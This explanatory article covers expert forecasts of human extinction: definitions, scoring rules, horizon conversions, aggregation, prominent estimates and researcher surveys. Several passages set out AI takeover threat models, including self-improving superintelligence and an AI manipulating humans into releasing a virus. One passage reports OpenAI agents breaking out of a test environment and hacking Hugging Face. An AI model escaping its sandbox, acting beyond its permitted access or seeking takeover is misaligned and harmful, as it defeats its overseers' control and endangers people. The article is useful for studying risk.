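# Expert predictions about human survival: surveys, forecasting tournaments and public bets

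## What is being predicted, and why can it not be checked in the usual way?

Expert predictions about human survival are numerical estimates of the chance that humanity dies out, or suffers a comparable disaster, usually by some stated date. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, specialists in nuclear and biological weapons, professional forecasters and public figures have made them. The estimates cover nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced AI, but since 2016 most of the surveys, tournaments and bets have concerned AI. The estimates differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more, and this disagreement cannot be settled the way a disagreement about tomorrow's weather can.

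Suppose one forecaster, Ada, gives a 1% chance of human extinction within ten years, and another, Ben, gives 10%. Some real estimates are as high as Ben's. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Tim Harford discussed the post in the *Financial Times* that month. Ada and Ben seem to disagree by a factor of ten, but whether they do depends on what each of them means by "human extinction".

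### Three different disasters

Human extinction is the death of all human beings, but some studies use a population threshold instead. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish completed extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce while people are still alive. If a virus sterilised everybody in the ninth year, humanity might be doomed, but Ben's forecast of extinction would still be wrong at the deadline because people would still be alive.

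Existential catastrophe is a wider category than human extinction. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Only one of his four classes, the "bangs", consists of sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything greater. In the other two, an advanced civilisation realises only a sliver of what was possible or gradually loses whatever made it valuable. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats human extinction as a useful concept that does not cover all the cases of interest. One case it leaves out is permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki describe as humanity losing all meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way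 to regain it, perhaps while remaining prosperous.

The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that global catastrophe has no single precise definition. Forecasting studies usually define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history meets that definition, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed perhaps a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

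Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster cannot give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole. Global and existential catastrophes overlap, but either can occur without the other. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity in two years, followed by a full recovery, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent loss of control over the future could be existential without killing anyone.

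P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that advanced AI causes extinction or a similar disaster. People often state it without a deadline or a definition. Suppose Ben's 10% is a p(doom) that includes permanent disempowerment, while Ada's 1% covers only the death of everyone. One person could hold both numbers without contradiction. To compare the two, we would need Ben to estimate how much of his 10% consists of outcomes in which everyone dies, because there is no general factor for converting one figure into the other.

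### Scoring Ada and Ben

Suppose the experts are all predicting the same thing, the death of every human being within ten years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied how often expert predictions come true, dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline, and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

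The standard tool for judging a forecast after the wait is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau for forecasts of rain. In the common version, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the squared difference between that number and the forecast, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.)

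Brier's worked example shows why the method suits weather. In a run of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another could do no better than say 30% every time, which would score 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. Ten forecasts were enough to distinguish some skill from none because it sometimes rained and sometimes did not. With a longer series, Brier could also examine what forecasters now call calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 10% chance, for example, should happen about one time in ten. He made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

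If humanity survives the decade, Ada scores 0.01² = 0.0001 and Ben scores 0.10² = 0.01. Ben's penalty is a hundred times Ada's, but that doesn't show that his forecast was worse. If the true chance of extinction were exactly 10%, Ben's forecast would be perfect, and he would still have a 90% chance of receiving this score.

The likelihood ratio is a better measure of how much the decade's outcome favours one forecaster over the other. It divides the probability Ada gave to survival, 99%, by the probability Ben gave, 90%, which yields 1.1. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two would now have about 52% confidence in Ada and 48% in Ben. If both repeated their forecasts every decade and humanity kept surviving, the observer would need more than three centuries to reach odds of 20 to 1 in Ada's favour.

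Extinction would be far more informative. The ratio would then be 10 to 1 for Ben, and the Brier scores would be 0.98 for Ada and 0.81 for him, but nobody would be left to calculate them. People can only ever record survival, which favours the lower number, whoever was right. A third forecaster who declared extinction impossible would therefore always have a perfect recorded score.

Changing the scoring rule does not remove this difficulty. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend logarithmic scoring, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They prefer it because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event occurs, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% receive Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.9998, but logarithmic scores of −4.6 and −9.2. A forecast of zero receives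 a logarithmic score of minus infinity. That is a good reason to use the rule on rare events that leave survivors, such as possible forerunners of a larger disaster. For extinction, the heavy penalties would apply only if it happened, and then no one would be left to impose them. After a decade of survival, Ada's and Ben's logarithmic scores would differ by only 0.095.

When engineers have few or no accidents to count, they can estimate the probability of an accident from the smaller failures that would cause it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller, observable failures, assigned a probability to each, and combined the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this works where people can specify in advance how a system may fail, as they largely can with reactors and aircraft. Frontier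 AI systems do not meet that condition, and researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to the catastrophe scenarios they write.

These predictions therefore rest on judgement. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the "best current subjective estimate", and his example is the first atomic test. Some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as a real risk for the purpose of making a decision, because those present could not rule it out. Ada's 1% likewise describes her evidence. Others can criticise it for ignoring evidence or contradicting her other beliefs, even though no outcome will ever refute it.

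### From decades to centuries

Extinction forecasts have different deadlines, which causes a lot of avoidable confusion. The XPT's organisers asked about many time horizons, as Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, while other estimates cover a single year or a century. Comparisons usually assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is r, humanity survives n years with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the total risk p is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The yearly risk is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT data, applies this conversion to forecasts for 2023 to 2100, with n = 78.

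| Stated risk | Per year | Per decade | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% in a decade (Ada) | 0.10% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 1 in 6 in a century | 0.18% | 1.8% | 16.7% |
| 10% in a decade (Ben) | 1.05% | 10% | 65% |

A one-in-six risk of extinction over a century implies less than a fifth of the yearly risk of a 10% chance over a decade, even though one in six is the larger probability. Multiplying the risk for one decade by ten doesn't give the risk for a century either. Ten decades at 10% each come to 65%, because each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

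The assumption of constant risk is reasonable for some hazards. Bostrom cites an estimate that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and there is little reason to expect this century to differ much from the last. The assumption is doubtful for man-made hazards. Bostrom says there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century apart from impacts from space. Someone who thinks the danger from AI lies mainly in the years when people first build very powerful systems may give 10% for the coming decade and very little for the decades after it. Assuming constant risk would turn that 10% into 65% for the century, which would misreport the person's view.

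The conversion also fails when the rate is uncertain. An observer who thinks Ada and Ben are equally likely to be right would put the risk for the first decade at 5.5%. At a constant rate, that becomes 43% over a century. But if one of the two is right throughout, the correct figure is the average of their century risks, about 37%. It is lower because each decade survived makes Ada's lower rate somewhat more credible.

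### Many forecasts, one number

Surveys and tournaments collect many answers but usually publish a single summary figure. The choice of summary can affect that figure more than the opinions of most participants do. If five forecasts of the same event are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 90%, the mean is 24.2%, the median (the middle value) is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 6.5%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root, and converting the result back to a probability.

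One person's 90% forecast contributes 18 of the mean's 24.2 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is instead sensitive to very low forecasts. If the most optimistic forecaster lowered their forecast from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean and the median would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.5% to 1.7%. A single forecast of exactly zero would make it zero. In the XPT, 5 of 157 forecasters gave exactly zero for extinction by 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excludes such answers from its calculations as nonsensical.

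Forecasters disagree about which summary is best. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts whose forecasts match Ada's and Ben's, 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is right and there is no telling which, the ordinary rules of probability give the mean. An argument for the geometric mean is that evidence that doubles everyone's odds also doubles the pooled odds, which is not generally true of the mean. The median has neither justification, but it resists extreme answers at both ends and has done well on questions that could be checked. On the XPT's short-range questions, taking the median improved on individual accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but it is unclear whether the same would hold for forecasts of extinction.

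### If and whether

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event assuming something else happens first, while an unconditional forecast also accounts for the chance that it doesn't. Someone who says "20% if anyone builds superhuman AI this century" agrees with someone who says "5% this century" if both think there is a 25% chance of anyone building it and no danger from AI otherwise.

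Karger and colleagues illustrate the relation with a tree of invented but plausible probabilities. In this tree, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. Annual world economic growth has a 45% chance of exceeding 15% by 2045 if AI passes that test, and a 10% chance if it fails. The probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is 20% if AI passes the test and growth exceeds 15%, 8% if only the first happens, 5% if only the second happens, and 1% if neither does. Weighting these by the chance of each outcome gives a 13.4% probability of catastrophe if AI passes the test, 1.4% if it fails, and 7.4% overall. Each of these three figures correctly answers a different question about AI catastrophe by 2070, so comparing one forecaster's 13.4% with another's overall estimate could make them appear to disagree when they don't.

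### How people obtain the numbers

An individual statement is a figure that one person offers in an interview, an article or a post. In a survey, researchers ask many people the same questions, and respondents normally answer alone and without any reward for accuracy. Members of a Delphi panel write down their estimates and reasons separately, then read one another's and revise their own. A forecasting tournament scores participants' predictions and often awards prizes for the best ones. Two people who disagree can make a bet, though in a bet on extinction the one who expects survival has to pay first, since nobody could collect afterwards. In a prediction market, many traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the current price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

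## What odds have prominent figures given?

Philosophers and scientists published odds on human survival well before anyone surveyed AI researchers or ran a tournament. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in *The End of the World* (1996) that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, lists this as an extinction risk of 30% or more, because Leslie gave 70% as the upper end for survival. A 30% risk over five centuries is about 7% a century if the rate is constant.

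Leslie was a leading defender of the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate humanity's future without looking at any particular hazard. As Bostrom summarises it, each of us should reason as if we were a random sample from everyone who will ever live. If trillions of people were still to come, we would be unusually early, so our position is evidence that fewer are coming.

The odds given by the doomsday argument depend heavily on what one counts. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott counted years. If we are looking at humanity at a random moment in its history, and it has existed for T years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). With T at 200,000, that gives 2.5% for the next 5,100 years and 0.05% for the next century. Leslie counted people instead. If about 117 billion people have lived so far and births over the next century add another 13 billion, the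 same formula gives 13/130, or 10%. That is 200 times Gott's figure for the next century, with no new evidence about nuclear weapons, viruses or anything else. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument may be sound in theory but that our situation doesn't meet some of the conditions for applying it.

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that putting the probability of an existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no deadline, and his definition of disaster includes outcomes that leave people alive. He describes two ways to estimate the probability. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong, give each item a probability, and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. The indirect way starts from general facts, such as the absence of any sign of aliens. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation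 visible across space must be extremely improbable, and if that step is still ahead of us, most civilisations like ours may destroy themselves. Bostrom concedes that the step may well be behind us, in which case we can infer little about our future from the absence of aliens.

He ranks the sudden disasters, putting deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He doesn't give them separate probabilities, so nobody can check how he got to 25%. He calls the figure his "subjective opinion" and adds that even 1% would justify serious attention.

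In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees put the odds that our present civilisation on Earth survives to 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". He worried that biotechnology and other new tools would let a small group, or one careless person, do damage that only states could do before, and he later bet Steven Pinker that such a disaster would happen. People could outlive their civilisation, so his figure is not a 50% chance of extinction. If the collapse of civilisation led to extinction one time in ten, it would imply about a 5% chance of extinction.

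Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave the most detailed breakdown. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 1 in 6. He attributed more than half of that risk, 1 in 10, to unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. He gave 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers, and 1 in 50 to other man-made dangers such as nanotechnology. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, natural pandemics and supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 each, and asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000.

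The figures for natural hazards have the firmest basis, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Bostrom accepts the general point but warns against relying on it too heavily, since even if the risk were high, only survivors would be around to examine the record. Ord's figures for man-made hazards are judgements, because those hazards have no comparable record. He asks readers to take them as showing "the right order of magnitude".

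Estimates differ even in their order of magnitude. In a reply to Ord the same year, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure. Fodor's figure is lower partly because he considered only one route to disaster. He said that nobody should take his estimates very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed. The AI researcher Rohin Shah then disputed some of Fodor's inputs and calculated a much higher figure using his own.

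### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

Lists of extinction estimates sometimes include a figure of 0.1% a year from the *Stern Review*, the report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. Stern had to compare present costs with benefits to people who live much later. Economists usually give later benefits less weight, but he argued that being born later doesn't make a person matter less, and that the only good reason to discount future welfare is that future people might never exist.

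Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year, so welfare a century from now counts for 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90% of welfare today. The same arithmetic gives a 9.5% risk of extinction in a century. But Stern chose the rate because his model needed a small positive one, not because he had studied what might kill everyone. A rate of 1% would have cut the weight of welfare a century ahead to 37%. Aird excludes the figure from his database because it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

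### September 2026

L'Express, citing a 2023 *New York Times* article, traces the term p(doom) to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with popularising it.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out, but gave no probability. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the probability at over 10% within the next decade.

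According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger called the risk from current (2026) models low. He feared superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better ones. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning such a system and was not clearly on track to get one. He gave no calculation leading from these premises to 10%. His figure doesn't convert into a risk per century because he ties the danger to one particular development.

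Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* the next day that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI kills everyone within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He argued that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves, and that such beings could design viruses, carry out cyberattacks or cause chaos just by talking to people. These are reasons to think the risk is real, but they don't favour 10% over 3% or 30%. Hinton was also judging somebody else's number, so his answer adds less than an independent estimate would.

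A few weeks later Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he doesn't say when the deaths would happen. He says he isn't claiming precision, and that the 50% reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain unresolved. That is a fair way to convey uncertainty, but unresolved disputes don't automatically lead to 50%. For example, if there are two independent questions, each equally likely to go well or badly, the risk is 25% if both have to go badly for everyone to die and 75% if one is enough.

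Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, gave a 70% chance of human extinction within three years. According to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, he meant the risk if governments do not regulate AI and the companies do not slow down together, and he thought that regulation or a slowdown was still quite possible. His overall forecast would depend on how likely he thinks those measures are and how much danger would remain after them. For example, if he gave them a 50% chance and thought they would cut the risk to 10%, his overall figure would be 40%.

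Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, also make a conditional claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superhuman AI made with present methods. They argue that engineers "grow" neural networks through training instead of designing them, and so cannot inspect a network's plans. They also argue that the goals developers aim for in training will not be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky declines to give a percentage. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Soares called everyone's death "the most likely outcome". He thinks an AI that was merely indifferent to humans could make the planet unlivable for them if it had any goal that more computers would help with.

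Paul Christiano, a researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without much sturdier alignment, and "most people" may then die, according to Sada El-Balad's *إنذار من داخل OpenAI.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يهدد بانقراض البشر خلال 3 سنوات*. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes two estimates from a lecture he gave in November 2026. He put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers take the fastest and easiest path. He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI stops a listener from living normally, because that person is dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage. The second estimate might include a severe cyberattack that killed nobody.

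### Those who put the risk very low

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blames the people who built the environment, saying that the agents did what their operators asked and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He also argues that evolution produced the drive to dominate, that machines have no reason to share it, and that language models don't understand the physical world, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. He has called doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", a comparison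 that doesn't give a numerical probability.

Better sandboxes would address the July incident. Hubinger agrees that current models pose little risk, but the two men disagree about future systems. LeCun's point about evolution counters the claim that AI will want power for its own sake, but not Soares's scenario, which requires only that an AI have a goal that more resources would help it achieve.

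The psychologist Steven Pinker also thinks that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI is dangerous but considers talk of doom counterproductive. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had challenged him to a debate. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his case doesn't depend on that view of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent again, and that at some point they will pass humans.

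That is a good answer to the first half of Pinker's objection but a weaker one to the second, because a very clever system might still have to wait for slow experiments before it could build a weapon. Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents. He gives no probability of extinction, while Alexander has put it at 20%.

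Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, argues that designing a lethal virus is only the first step. Somebody then has to make it with the right sequence, temperature and order of operations, and if one piece is out of place "the whole thing collapses". He adds that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but few people build them because governments control the materials. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a clever enough AI system could trick a human into making and releasing the virus. The system would then not have to do the physical work itself, but the chemistry would still be difficult.

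Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who previously worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, argues that an AI system could not simply log in to nuclear controls, because they are cut off from the public internet. She cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities after someone carried it in on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that an attacker with human help can cross such a gap. Khlaaf also objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that the extinction forecasts give too little detail to test. Soares thinks the details don't matter, because a superintelligent system would find methods that people cannot imagine. Xing calls this "handwaving", and he is right that it makes the claim almost impossible to test in advance. But the evidence he and Khlaaf offer comes from barriers that have held against human attackers.

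In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) disputes the step that Hubinger's forecast depends on. He accepts that some AI systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying language model. But he sees a wide gap between improving components towards goals that people set and a process that keeps itself going without people. He compares the problem to the origin of life, where chemists have made many of the parts of a living cell but never a whole one. The comparison shows that having the parts doesn't guarantee the whole, though it is less relevant to AI that improves quickly while people are still helping.

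Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the RAND Corporation, rejects the practice of stating odds. He calls such estimates "prophecies" in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He and his colleagues examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but all three routes required human action, and anyone attempting one would face major obstacles.

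### The estimates side by side

The last column assumes a constant risk. It is blank where the speaker set no deadline, attached a condition, or described a danger that would not recur at a steady rate.

| Who | Event | Deadline and condition | Estimate | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott, 1993 | Extinction | 5,100 years | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | 7% or more |
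| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | None | 25% or more | |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | 2100 | 50% or more | 51% or more |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI, one route | 100 years | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | 10% "not unreasonable" | |
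| Irving, 2026 | AI kills all humans | None | About 50% | |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | 3 years, if no regulation or slowdown | 70% | |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | None, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Near certain | |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | None, if developers take the fastest path | About 50% | |
| Christiano, 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life for a listener | 1 year | Maybe 20% | |
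| LeCun, 2026 | Doom from AI | None | Less likely than nuclear holocaust | |
| Pinker, Xing, Khlaaf, 2026 | Extinction from AI | None | No figure | |

Estimates from other well-known people are even harder to interpret. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%.

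### Which numbers become famous

Hubinger's 10% was lower than several figures already in circulation, and the warning was not new, but this time it reached a larger audience. Klainerman reports that Coxon's thread drew more than 170 million views within days. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, says the posts may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about the speed of AI's progress. It also criticises the coverage for assuming that those who make a technology must know best. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that Coxon can testify to what his colleagues believe because he worked at both companies, but that whether humanity will die out by 2030 is a different question. Marcus thinks it will not.

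Some people suspect a commercial motive behind the warnings. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. LeCun, who disputes the warnings, calls them the worst marketing campaign imaginable, but neither view is evidence about whether 10% is too high.

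Selection distorts the picture more. People who think extinction is a fantasy rarely offer a percentage, and newspapers have little reason to print one if they do. Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts would say 1% if asked, and the other ten would say 50%. The average would be 5.9%. If all ten worried experts speak up but only nine of the others do, the published average is about 27%, even though everyone has been honest. Within two days of Coxon's first post, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) had collected warnings from nine experts. Published estimates are also not independent. Aird notes that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates and talked at length, so ten similar numbers may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

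Three accounts also misstate forecasts in ways that make them more dramatic or more personal. L'Express attributes Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Wilkins begins by giving Christiano's 50-50 estimate a deadline of about a year, although in the quotation only the 20% estimate has a deadline.

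A speaker who gives a new number has not necessarily changed their mind. Hinton gave 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026 and called such figures "just making a wild guess". A month later he gave 10% on *Newsnight*, but that question specified the death of all humans within ten years, so the two answers may reflect the same opinion. Christiano said in 2019 that failure to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. He added that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again. His 2026 figures concern takeover and disrupted lives, so they are not comparable with the 2019 figure. His September statement is better evidence that he has become more worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano "now" saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

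In a single 2014 interview, Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI risk at Oxford, first indicated a two-thirds chance that humanity would survive AI, then settled on 50% for truly superintelligent AI and 60% for AI in general. "This number fluctuates a lot," he said. Aird believes that Shah raised his estimate from about 5% to about 9% in 2020 because he had become more pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI ability. Shah's revision is more informative than Armstrong's because someone who disagrees with Shah can argue about whether such jumps are likely.

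The probability that a forecaster gives for a catastrophe by a fixed date should fall over time, even if the forecaster learns nothing new. Rees gave even odds for the 97 years from 2003 to the end of the century. At a constant rate, a person with the same view in 2026 would give 41% for the remaining 74 years. The deadline in Hubinger's forecast for the "next decade" moves with the date on which he makes it. If he repeats his 10% in 2030, that will be a new forecast with a deadline of 2040.

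## What have surveys of researchers found?

Surveys can collect estimates from people who would never have published one, which removes some of the selection bias in the well-known estimates. Some bias remains because organisers choose whom to ask and respondents choose whether to answer. Median estimates in these surveys range from 5% to 25% or higher, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in who was sampled.

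### The 2008 Oxford conference

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the results of an informal survey at a four-day conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford that July. Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
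|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes together | | | 19% |

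AI and nanotechnology weapons tied as the most likely causes of extinction. The median estimate for AI was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, as if respondents expected an AI able to kill a billion people to go on to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction was a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths.

A 19% risk by 2100 is equivalent to about 21% a century at a constant rate. The medians for the listed causes would combine to about 16% if the causes were independent and nuclear war were counted only as part of all wars. Participants could name dangers missing from the list, and several suggested a totalitarian world government, ecological collapse or something nobody had thought of. Those might account for the remaining three percentage points, although medians from separate questions need not add up to the median for the total.

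Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They suspect several biases, including the tendency to give a higher total after considering the causes one by one. They also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If 40 people answered a question and another ten left it blank because they thought the risk was zero, the correct median would lie between the 15th and 16th lowest of the 40 answers, not between the 20th and 21st. Sandberg and Bostrom plot the individual answers but don't state how many people replied. A larger problem is that the respondents were attending a four-day conference about extinction, and people who don't take the subject seriously don't usually go to one.

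### Four groups of AI specialists

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of specialists about AI alone. The AI researcher Donald Michie had already polled 67 British and American computer scientists about AI in 1972. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

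In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

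| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 18% |

The overall mean of 18% mostly reflects the conference groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised conferences that these respondents attended, so they knew who was asking. The group with the highest estimate was also the most likely to reply. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the mean to about 12%, though this assumes that the Greek researchers who replied resembled the nine in ten who didn't.

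The 18% is also conditional on someone building such a machine. When asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 28 respondents ticked "never", but only seven did so for the year by which it would be 50% likely. An unconditional figure would therefore be lower, though probably not by much.

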